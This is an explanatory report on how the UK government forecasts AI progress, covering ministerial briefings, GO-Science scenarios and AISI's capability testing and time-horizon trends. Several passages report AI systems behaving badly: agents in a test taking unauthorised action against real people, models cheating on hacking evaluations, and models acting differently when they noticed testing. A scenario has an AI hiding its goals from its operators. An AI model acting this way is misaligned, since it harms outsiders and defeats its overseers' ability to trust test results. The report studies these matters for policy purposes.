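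Governments could use AI systems instead of human forecasters, but whether these systems can match the best humans is disputed. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat the best AI systems in each of four quarterly contests on Metaculus between mid-2024 and mid-2025, by a larger margin at the end than at the start. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that AI systems have since caught up, citing their profits on prediction markets. Even if they have, a government using them would be relying on a developer's product to forecast that developer's progress.

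A state-run panel could see test results that no tournament has had access to. IARPA's analysts could read secret files, and a government that tests unreleased AI models could likewise show the results to panelists with security clearance. Without such access, its panel would know no more than LEAP's. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was not public, and the pessimists on LEAP's panel were reasoning from the models they could use.

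## Industry briefings and the UK's AI scenarios, 2023 to 2026

Unlike forecasting panels, ministers can ask the heads of AI companies to come and see them. On 24 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. The meeting is the clearest case of developers' views helping to set a state's agenda.

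### What the chief executives told Sunak

According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement issued on the day of the meeting, Rishi Sunak and the chief executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The chief executives agreed to work with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. Three years later, Sunak described the meeting to The New York Times, in an article that also ran in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He recalled his visitors telling him that AI was improving faster and faster, and that this would greatly affect jobs, national security and the work of government. He said the pace was "surprising even to them".

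TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people who knew about the meeting, reports that Sunak himself raised the dangers. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, he surprised his guests by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI's risks with those of pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration became public only on 30 May, after the meeting, so either he had heard about it early or the two people confused separate events. Each chief executive agreed to let British officials test new models before release, a commitment no other government had obtained, and Sunak invited all three to a summit on AI safety that November.

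When Sunak promised "early or priority access" in June, his staff were still working out what that meant. Officials asked for the models' trained parameters, and the companies refused. The officials then realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and they conceded privately that asking had been a mistake. They also thought staying on good terms with the companies was more important than winning the argument. In return, the companies agreed not to log the government's tests on their servers.

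*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak was pressing other governments in October to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded, as the declaration that 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed at Bletchley Park on 1 November referred to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak used the summit to turn his taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. He also announced that companies would give governments early access to their systems, though with few details, according to *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023). The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* credited him with concrete announcements that nobody could have counted on beforehand.

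The Star's article oversimplifies a little in tracing the institute to the Downing Street meeting. The taskforce was already a month old by then, and GO-Science had been consulting experts on advanced AI since April. In March, a large group of researchers and entrepreneurs had publicly called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so Sunak could have heard the same warning from people who weren't selling AI. The chief executives added authority and access. "The very pioneers of AI are warning us," Sunak told a technology conference in London that June.

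The institute also had a link to a developer through its chair, Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who helped to found it. He had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake when he joined. Anthropic was worth about \$4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for a value of \$900 billion by May 2026, so he gave up a large potential gain. Selling removed his financial interest, but he presumably kept the beliefs about AI that led him to invest.

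### Was the warning right?

The chief executives were right about the speed of AI progress, while most outside forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expected slower progress than occurred. The executives were also right about national security, at least for hacking. In 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that takes a skilled person about 20 hours, and Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release publicly. The evidence on jobs is weaker. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science reported that hiring had slowed more in entry-level work and in jobs exposed to AI, but found little robust evidence that AI was the cause. Nobody can yet judge the warning about existential threats, which came without a date or a probability.

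It is hard to judge how much credit the companies deserve. Sunak described their message three years afterwards, when he knew how fast AI had moved, and "surprising even to them" is too vague to check against what happened. The companies also benefited from being thought powerful. The Government Office for Science pointed this out five months after the meeting in *Future risks of frontier AI*, a paper written for the summit. It noted that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it. Companies needed investors and users to believe in their models, and GO-Science thought this was highly likely to influence what industry figures said in private as well as in public.

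The same paper also acknowledged that people inside the companies might know more than anyone else about the next generation of models. A minister who hears a warning from them cannot tell how much of it is knowledge and how much is salesmanship. Sunak's response did not require him to decide, because a body that tests models is worth having if the warning is true, and its tests will eventually show if the warning is false.

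### How GO-Science built its 2023 scenarios

While Sunak prepared for the summit, GO-Science consulted more than 70 people from industry, universities and policy making, and summarised five scenarios for 2030 in its October paper. The full set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024 but did not come out until April 2025.

The team began with 27 important but uncertain factors, such as whether AI would improve itself or whether chips would run short, and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI would be, how open access to it would be, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it and how far countries would cooperate. They wrote two extreme outcomes for each. For capability, the low extreme was gradual improvement in systems that answer requests under human oversight, and the high extreme was an early AGI that could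 act on its own, improve itself and set its own goals. The five pairs of outcomes gave 32 possible combinations.

The next step was morphological analysis, a method of finding inconsistent combinations of outcomes. Experts took each pair of outcomes from different uncertainties and judged whether the two could plausibly occur together. Ruling out one pair eliminates eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still take either value. Only 13 combinations remained. If the experts worked purely by pairs, they must have ruled out at least three pairs, since two could eliminate no more than 16 combinations.

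"Unpredictable Advanced AI" shows how a combination could survive despite a pair that fitted badly. It joins high capability, open access, unsafe systems, low use and low cooperation, and most of the ten pairs among these features fit what the experts expected. They thought that safety measures would lag behind rapid progress, that an arms race might accompany high capability, that open systems would be easier to misuse, and that people would avoid systems they did not trust. The pair that fitted badly was high capability and open access. The experts associated high capability with large companies that control access, because only those companies could afford the computing power, and they expected open models to catch up only if progress slowed.

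A bad fit was allowed, but the writers had to explain it. In their story, a conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips, so open-source developers focus on designs that need less computing power. Several prominent developers leave the big companies to help them. In the late 2020s, the open-source developers combine narrow systems into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks, and the big companies take a few weeks to catch up.

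One possible combination is low capability, controlled access, unsafe systems, high use and high cooperation. The experts thought that slow progress would let open models catch up, that unsafe systems would lose users, and that cooperation would make systems safer. At least three of the ten pairs therefore conflict, and there is no obvious way to reconcile them all. The method discards combinations like this.

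Experts then voted on the remaining 13 and chose five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting. GO-Science scored each from 1 to 5.

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Openness of access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
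| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Voting for variety left out the combination of outcomes that the experts' own judgments pointed to most directly. The experts had linked high capability with controlled access, poor safety and little cooperation, but none of the five scenarios combines all four, because both highly capable scenarios with controlled access score well on safety. Outcomes that fit together are not necessarily likely, but a minister who planned with this set would have missed that combination.

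GO-Science also deliberately included no largely benign future among its five scenarios, and it left out any new action by the British government so that officials could test their own ideas against each one. That makes sense for testing policies, but anyone who read the five as a fair sample of what might happen would have been too pessimistic.

### The 2023 papers and AI in late 2026

The range of the scenarios and several firmer statements in the papers can already be checked against events, four years before the target date.

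| What the 2023 papers expected or thought possible | What has happened |
|---|---|
| At the low extreme, AI in 2030 still only answers requests under human oversight | By early 2026, agents could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours |
| Open-source developers surprise everyone with autonomous agents in the late 2020s | Agents arrived by 2025, mainly from the big companies |
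| High-quality text for training might run out as early as 2026 | GO-Science now says that public text may run out before 2030 |
| Public interest in chatbots seemed to be slowing in mid-2023 | ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025 |
| A few large companies would stay at the frontier | They have, though Chinese companies are now close behind |

The lowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", was too low. It has the big companies only just moving beyond advanced generative AI in 2030, a point they had passed by 2025. At the high end, the papers ruled out almost nothing. The experts' dates for AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never, and several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of it possible within five to ten years. A range that wide cannot be wrong, but it doesn't help a government decide when to act.

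GO-Science also gave its scenarios turning points in 2025, the closest they come to dated forecasts. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI" a conflict cut off chips that year, and in "AI Disrupts the Workforce" a worldwide shortage of data centres pushed companies towards narrow systems that need less computing power. Neither happened. Companies kept building general models, and by 2026 they were planning data centres that would rank among the largest infrastructure projects in history.

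The October 2023 paper described two camps on what would drive progress. One expected existing designs to be enough, given more computing power and data, while the other thought that scaling would hit limits and that progress would need significant new ideas. Both were partly right. The basic design is still in use, but since mid-2024 the largest gains have come from a later stage of training, in which models learn to work through a problem before answering. The paper mentioned such research but did not suggest it would matter so much.

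The 2023 report includes superintelligence, meaning AI that improves itself until it exceeds everyone at everything, only as a "wildcard", a radical outcome considered possible but not likely by 2030. It is too early to know whether that judgement was right. But GO-Science now includes AI systems automating AI research and "rapid recursive improvements" in one of its five main scenarios.

### The 2026 update

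In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios, written with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It used the same method, but with six uncertainties, because it now treats job losses separately from how widely people use AI. The scenarios fall into three trajectories of AI capability.

If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030. In one version of this future, "Slow Burn", organisations are cautious and the economy changes little. In the other, "Open Frontier", open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, bringing cheap AI and serious attacks. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and the two scenarios differ mainly in whether it helps workers ("Augmented Growth") or replaces them ("Transformation Economy"). If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts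 at virtually everything from 2029, and a leading system hides its own goals from the people who run it.

The last scenario, "Take-Off", provides the combination missing from the 2023 set. GO-Science gave it a safety score of 1, down from 4 for its predecessor, and a cooperation score of 1, down from 2. To balance risks with opportunities, GO-Science also made "Augmented Growth" more hopeful than any of the earlier scenarios. The lowest capability score now means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026, which corrects the fault that made "AI Disappoints" fail.

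The UK's scenarios may still understate how fast AI could progress. In the slow trajectory, AI supports scientific advances but struggles to produce new insights. AI far outperforms experts in mathematics only in the middle and faster trajectories. Twelve weeks after the scenarios came out, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians directed that work, and one proof doesn't establish a trajectory, but the result would be surprising if progress were about to stall.

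The middle trajectory also looks slow for what GO-Science calls a continuation. By 2030, AI in that trajectory completes tasks in software and similar subjects that would take a person a month or longer. According to the evidence annex, the length of such tasks doubles every seven months. At that rate, the 12 hours that GO-Science reports for February 2026 would grow to a working month by mid-2028 and nearly two working years by the end of 2030. The recent pace was even faster, with task length rising from four minutes in March 2024 to those 12 hours, which means it doubled about every three months. GO-Science warns that this measure covers neat, checkable tasks and that its scenarios are not an extrapolation from any single benchmark. That is a fair reason to be cautious about messy office work, but a weak one for software, which the measure covers.

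### Where the evidence came from

The people behind the update were fairly independent of the developers. Of the 16 outside experts GO-Science thanks, one worked for a leading developer, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and another for IBM. Most of the rest came from universities and research institutes. The evidence they reviewed was less independent. Here are ten of the main claims about AI capabilities and their dangers, with the sources GO-Science cites.

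| Claim | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months | METR | Independent evaluator |
| The performance of the leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every ten months since 2020 | Epoch AI | Independent research group |
| Public text for training may run out before 2030 | Epoch AI | Independent research group |
| AI outperforms experts with doctorates on some open-ended science questions | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | International expert panel |
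| AI finds it much harder to learn tasks whose results nobody can check automatically | Research papers | Academics |
| AI that develops AI could create a loop of faster and faster progress | AISI | Government |
| Training after the first stage now brings the largest gains | OpenAI and a Google DeepMind researcher | Developers |
| AI systems crossed critical thresholds of danger in 2025 | Anthropic | Developer |
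| AI carried out 80 to 90% of a Chinese espionage campaign | Anthropic | Developer |
| Companies already use AI to speed up key parts of their own research | Mostly statements by technology companies and their staff | Developers and other companies |

Outsiders therefore supply most of the evidence on how fast AI is improving. Most of the evidence on why it is improving, how dangerous the models are and how much the models speed up research still comes from developers.

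GO-Science says that AI systems crossed critical thresholds in 2025 and were "found" to substantially increase the risk of severe misuse. It cites Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of stronger safeguards for a new model. But Anthropic had said that the safeguards were a precaution and that it had not determined whether the model had crossed its threshold. GO-Science presented this hedged statement as a firm finding. This is a different problem from exaggeration by developers, and checking the original announcement would have prevented it.

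The claim about AI research matters most because the whole take-off trajectory depends on it. As evidence of companies' progress in automating their own research, GO-Science cites a post on X, an Amazon announcement about its coding tool, a market analysis, and news reports of statements by two chief executives. Satya Nadella said that AI wrote up to 30% of Microsoft's code, and Altman predicted that OpenAI would have a legitimate AI researcher by 2028. None of these sources measures how much AI speeds up research. Better public evidence hardly existed, so the problem is less a failure of GO-Science than the limited information available to governments.

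AISI is the British government body best placed to fill such gaps, and it helped write the scenarios. Yet the annex cites no results from its tests of models. It draws on the institute for the argument about the feedback loop and for a study of how much freedom financial software gives AI agents. TIME reported in 2025 that the institute often kept its test results private for security and intellectual property reasons. The authors may have known more than they could publish. If so, other departments have to take the capability scenarios on trust or rely on the public sources.

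### Should the scenarios have probabilities?

GO-Science left likelihoods out of scope on the grounds that AI presents deep uncertainty, in which even the range of outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this. In 2023 it also called quantitative forecasting a limited tool that often under- or overestimates technical progress, draws on narrow pools of experts and leaves out law, culture and public acceptance. Results from the forecasting tournaments support the criticism that forecasts often misjudge technical progress.

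Assigning probabilities to the scenarios also raises practical problems. The five scenarios can overlap, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%. They also leave out anything the British government might do, so any probability would apply to a world that ministers are trying to prevent. Finally, a detailed scenario is unlikely to come true in full, even when it is right in outline. If it contains six independent details, each with a 50% chance, the chance that all six come true is $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%, and publishing that figure would mislead people.

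These objections apply only weakly to the three trajectories. In 2030, AI will outperform people at a minority of tasks, match most people at most tasks, or beat experts at nearly all tasks, and a panel could put a probability on each outcome. Forecasters could be scored if the definitions were tightened and someone independent judged the result.

Officials would not need precise numbers. Suppose that a programme costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, but only if AI takes off. It is worth paying for when the probability of take-off, $p$, satisfies

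$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

A programme that costs £50 million and would prevent a loss of £2 billion is worth funding if the chance of take-off is above 2.5%. An official only has to know whether the chance is above or below that threshold, which is much easier than estimating it exactly, but calling take-off "outside the scope" leaves that question unanswered.

GO-Science already expresses probabilities in words. The update says that by 2030 AI systems will "likely" operate even more autonomously, and the 2023 paper says that many experts see an existential threat as "highly unlikely". British intelligence assessments use a fixed scale for such phrases, on which "highly unlikely" means roughly 10 to 20%. Most people would find that an alarming probability for the end of humanity. The experts may have meant one in a million, but the paper doesn't make clear what probability they had in mind.

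Numerical forecasts also have risks. Ministers may plan only for the most likely trajectory, and the forecast may be poor, like the 20% probability given for solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. But officials can compare a poor forecast with what happened and trust the forecasters less next time.

Departments that use the scenarios still have to judge how likely they are. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set for its own planning, it treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption. It kept "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. It reasoned that the important question for health and care was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. The department may well be right, but its choice amounts to a forecast that progress will not slow, and it gave no probability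 that anyone could check in 2030.

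## State testing of models and trend extrapolation, 2023 to 2026

A government that runs the same tests on successive models can measure the speed of progress and project it forward without relying on developers' forecasts. AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. It had published many test results by the time GO-Science wrote its 2026 scenarios, which did not cite them.

### How AISI turns test results into a trend

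AISI's most developed trend concerns hacking. Its staff keep a collection of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. They timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

They then run each model on every task several times. They allow it 2.5 million tokens per attempt, tokens being the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the cap limits how long a model can work on a problem. From the successes and failures they estimate the model's time horizon. AISI took this step from METR, whose researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR assumes that a model's chance of success, $p$, falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

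$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The values of $h$ and $\beta$ are those that best fit the results. The model's chance of success is 50% when $t$ equals $h$ and 80% when $t$ equals $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an $h$ of about 12 hours and a $\beta$ of about 0.6, so its 80% time horizon was only about 70 minutes. Because the two horizons can differ by a factor of ten, a quoted time horizon can be misleading without its success rate.

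A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can be much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates. AISI fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, because the logarithm of a quantity that doubles at regular intervals rises in a straight line. If the natural logarithm rises by $b$ each month, the doubling time is $\ln 2 / b$ months.

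The state does each of these steps itself, except supplying the model. AISI writes the tasks, finds the experts, runs the tests and draws the trend line. It also developed Inspect, the free software to which METR moved its own testing in January 2026. But AISI still needs the companies' cooperation to get access to models, and has since lost access in at least one case.

### The *Frontier AI Trends Report*

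In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of results from more than 30 systems. The table gives the main results.

| What AISI tested | Early result | Result by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
| Hacking tasks that usually need ten years' experience | No successes | First model to complete any |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% |
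| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the score of experts with doctorates in 2022 | 60% above it |
| Advice on laboratory experiments that go wrong | First model to beat the experts in mid-2024 | Almost 90% above the experts' score |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% |

The experts scored only 38% on the biology questions, so "60% above" means that the best model scored about 61%. AISI also tested whether models help non-experts. Those who used a frontier model to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan, compared with those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have.

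Most of these measures are much more useful for detecting change than for forecasting. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the rise from 9% to 50% must level off soon, however much the models improve. A comparison with experts shows when models overtook them but little about what comes next. Forecasters prefer task length because it has no ceiling. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete half the time was doubling roughly every eight months. It called this an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress might have been faster.

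AISI said its report "should not be read as a forecast". It said the trend might plausibly lead to AGI "in the coming years", but gave no date or probability. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government promised regular editions and ruled out policy recommendations. This caution suits a testing body, but a minister deciding what to fund next year still has to project the trend, and will do it less carefully than AISI's statisticians would.

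Even AISI's description of current capabilities went out of date quickly. In December, it reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. In one simulated network, they could often complete the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two. Four months later, a model completed a 32-step attack.

### Calculating a doubling time

Two measurements are enough for a rough doubling time. If the horizon was $h_1$ and had grown to $h_2$ after a time $\Delta t$, the doubling time is

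$$d = \frac{\Delta t \cdot \ln 2}{\ln(h_2/h_1)}$$

The Government Office for Science's scenarios include METR time horizons of 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 180 in 23 months, which implies an average doubling time of about 3.1 months (23 × ln 2 / ln 180).

METR fits a line to many models, and the doubling time it finds depends on where the line starts. The doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except for the one in the last row. The other columns show what each doubling time would imply for a model with a 12-hour horizon.

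| Measurements | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 12 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 44 hours |
| Best models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours |
| Best models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 206 hours |
| GO-Science's two endpoints | 3.1 months | 15 times | 180 hours |

The forecasts for February 2027 run from about one working week to about five. Models would complete tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, by the end of 2027 on the fastest trend and in early 2030 on the slowest. METR's later fits, which include models up to April 2026, hardly changed the two longer trends. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* gives their doubling times as about 188 days for all models and 129 days for models since 2023.

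A growth rate calculated from two endpoints can mislead because it depends on which starting point is chosen. METR estimates that the original GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so the best models had hardly improved on this measure by March 2024. A calculation that starts in March 2024 leaves out that flat year. Starting from GPT-4 instead gives a doubling time of about 4.6 months and lowers the growth expected in a year from 15 times to about six times.

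The other endpoint is less certain than GO-Science's round number suggests. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR counts only tasks it has kept private. The model did unusually well on a handful of public machine learning problems. Although METR is independent of the developers, it had to ask Anthropic whether the model had been trained on those problems. Anthropic said it had not, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR considers the scores legitimate.

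The estimate is also unexpectedly sensitive to results on very easy tasks. When METR's analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% success at a longer task length. In March 2026, METR also corrected a modelling mistake that had lengthened recent horizons by up to a quarter.

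Such errors affect doubling times much less, because the formula uses only the logarithm of the ratio of the two horizons. With 7 hours 11 minutes as the endpoint, GO-Science's figures would give a doubling time of 3.4 months instead of 3.1. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a different set of tasks, whose lengths a language model estimated. It puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours but finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's since 2023. A government can therefore be reasonably confident that the horizon is doubling a few times a year, but much less confident in any particular number of hours.

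### Four months instead of eight

In February 2026 AISI's staff calculated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. They did not publish this, so the public estimate was still December's figure of eight months. On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, reported in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AISI assessed frontier capabilities to be doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

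If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ in a year. A doubling time of eight months gives $2^{1.5}$, or 2.8 times, and four months gives $2^{3}$, or 8 times. AISI's unrounded 4.7 months gives 5.9 times. Over two years, the eight-month forecast gives 8 times and the four-month forecast gives 64 times. A department that expected to need new defences when models could handle tasks 16 times as long as today's would have 32 months to prepare on the old eight-month estimate and 16 on the new four-month one.

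Part of the apparent acceleration probably comes from the choice of period. AISI's December estimate included models from as far back as early 2023, while the newer one starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024, which developers trained to work through a problem before answering. METR's estimated doubling times are also shorter when it leaves out the earlier years. Still, the newer AISI estimate is a sensible basis for planning, because it describes the kind of model that companies now build. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results for the same period.

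The letter also dropped a qualification. The doubling is in the length of task a model can complete, and a model that can manage a two-hour task is not necessarily twice as capable or dangerous as one that can manage a one-hour task. But Kendall and Jarvis told businesses to plan for rapid increases in AI capability over the next year, and this was a government forecast based on the government's own measurements. The letter appeared eight days after the announcement that prompted it, whereas the average OTA study took 18 months.

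### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. AISI had tested the model before release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the 32-step network attack that AISI calls "The Last Ones". It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

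Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten.

These results were well ahead of the trend. AISI had estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Reaching eight hours from there would take almost five doublings, or until about August 2027 at 4.7 months per doubling and the end of 2028 at eight months. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released, which would make the expected dates somewhat earlier. But these caveats are unlikely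 to explain a result that came in April 2026, about 16 months before even the faster trend would predict.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured the jump more broadly and found a smaller one. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle were doubling every 4.7 months, a model seven months ahead would handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the trend predicted.

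The review also distinguished two skills that Anthropic had advertised together. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting a known weakness, but it was unclear whether it was much better at finding weaknesses. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to \$100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

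Some of the confusion arose because Anthropic had two versions of the model. Sceptics were right that the early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, but the version partners received in April was much stronger. A state laboratory tests whichever version a developer supplies, so the trend it measures can jump or stall for reasons unrelated to its tests.

About a third of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index used scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had published about their own models. The rest included AISI's tests. Without those tests, the public case for a jump would have depended more on the company announcing it.

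A government could have been ready for Mythos Preview even though nobody could have predicted it from the trend line. A department that routinely prepared for what the trend implied a year ahead would have covered nearly all of Epoch AI's interval, whose upper end is 13 months.

### Limits of the tests

Models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of 228 tasks as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Mythos Preview was probably already past that point. AISI's longest hacking task takes 12 hours, and without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

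Saturation makes forecasts harder to score as well as to make. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The forecaster started from the old seven-month trend and added a little for recent speed. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours by February and Mythos Preview probably reached 16 by April, so the forecast was almost certainly too low, though METR's existing tasks could not show by how much.

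Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but someone has to time people on them. METR has 31 tasks of at least eight hours and has timed people on only five. It estimates the length of the others, and it found that only 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. This noise tends to exaggerate the length of the longest tasks. METR's analyst thought that correcting for it might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. AISI's present simulations have no active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so AISI cannot say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. It is building simulations with active defenders.

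Harder tests carry risks. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It tightened its testing security afterwards. A government that wants to measure the strongest models has to pay to contain them as well as run them.

Testers can also understate a model's ability. A model does better with good instructions, suitable tools and more tokens, and AISI often has neither the time nor the access to find the best it can do. In one experiment, two weeks of work on one model's tools and instructions raised its success rate on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup also matched the old one's performance with about 13% of the tokens.

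Understating every model's horizon by the same proportion does not affect the trend. If testers measure half of every model's true horizon, the ratio $h_2/h_1$ and the doubling time stay the same. This is why AISI keeps its token cap fixed. But newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. If the cap halves an old model's horizon but cuts a new one's to an eighth, the measured trend misses two doublings. AISI reported in the summer of 2026 that raising the caps changes how fast the frontier appears to move, as well as how capable each model looks. A government would do better to publish two trends, one with the fixed cap and one with as many tokens as its budget allows.

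Models can distort the results too. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so METR has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a figure. A model might also deliberately do badly. AISI's staff searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests for signs of this and found none, although a few models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search relied on the reasoning that models wrote down, so it would have missed a model that did badly on purpose without writing that down.

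The best trends are also limited to a narrow range of work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its experts had no prior context for the tasks, like a new employee, so they took longer than someone who knows the system would. Like GO-Science, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* says that such tasks are neater than most real work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, so an official may apply the doubling time to accounting, for example, but should not apply the number of hours.

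The measure also does not cover teams of agents. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or programs could do them at once. That definition is reasonable, but the 10,000 agents that found the Navier–Stokes solution worked in parallel, on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. No trend in the time horizon of a single agent would have led a government to expect that result in September 2026.

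Any trend can break. AISI says its exponential curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and the arrival of reasoning models steepened it in late 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* gives a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as its best guess, but says progress might instead speed up if models begin to accelerate research inside AI companies. State testers can detect either change only after a model shows it. They would see it later than the developer but sooner than a government that waited for published studies.

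### The American centre and the international report

The United States has a similar testing body in the Department of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. The two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

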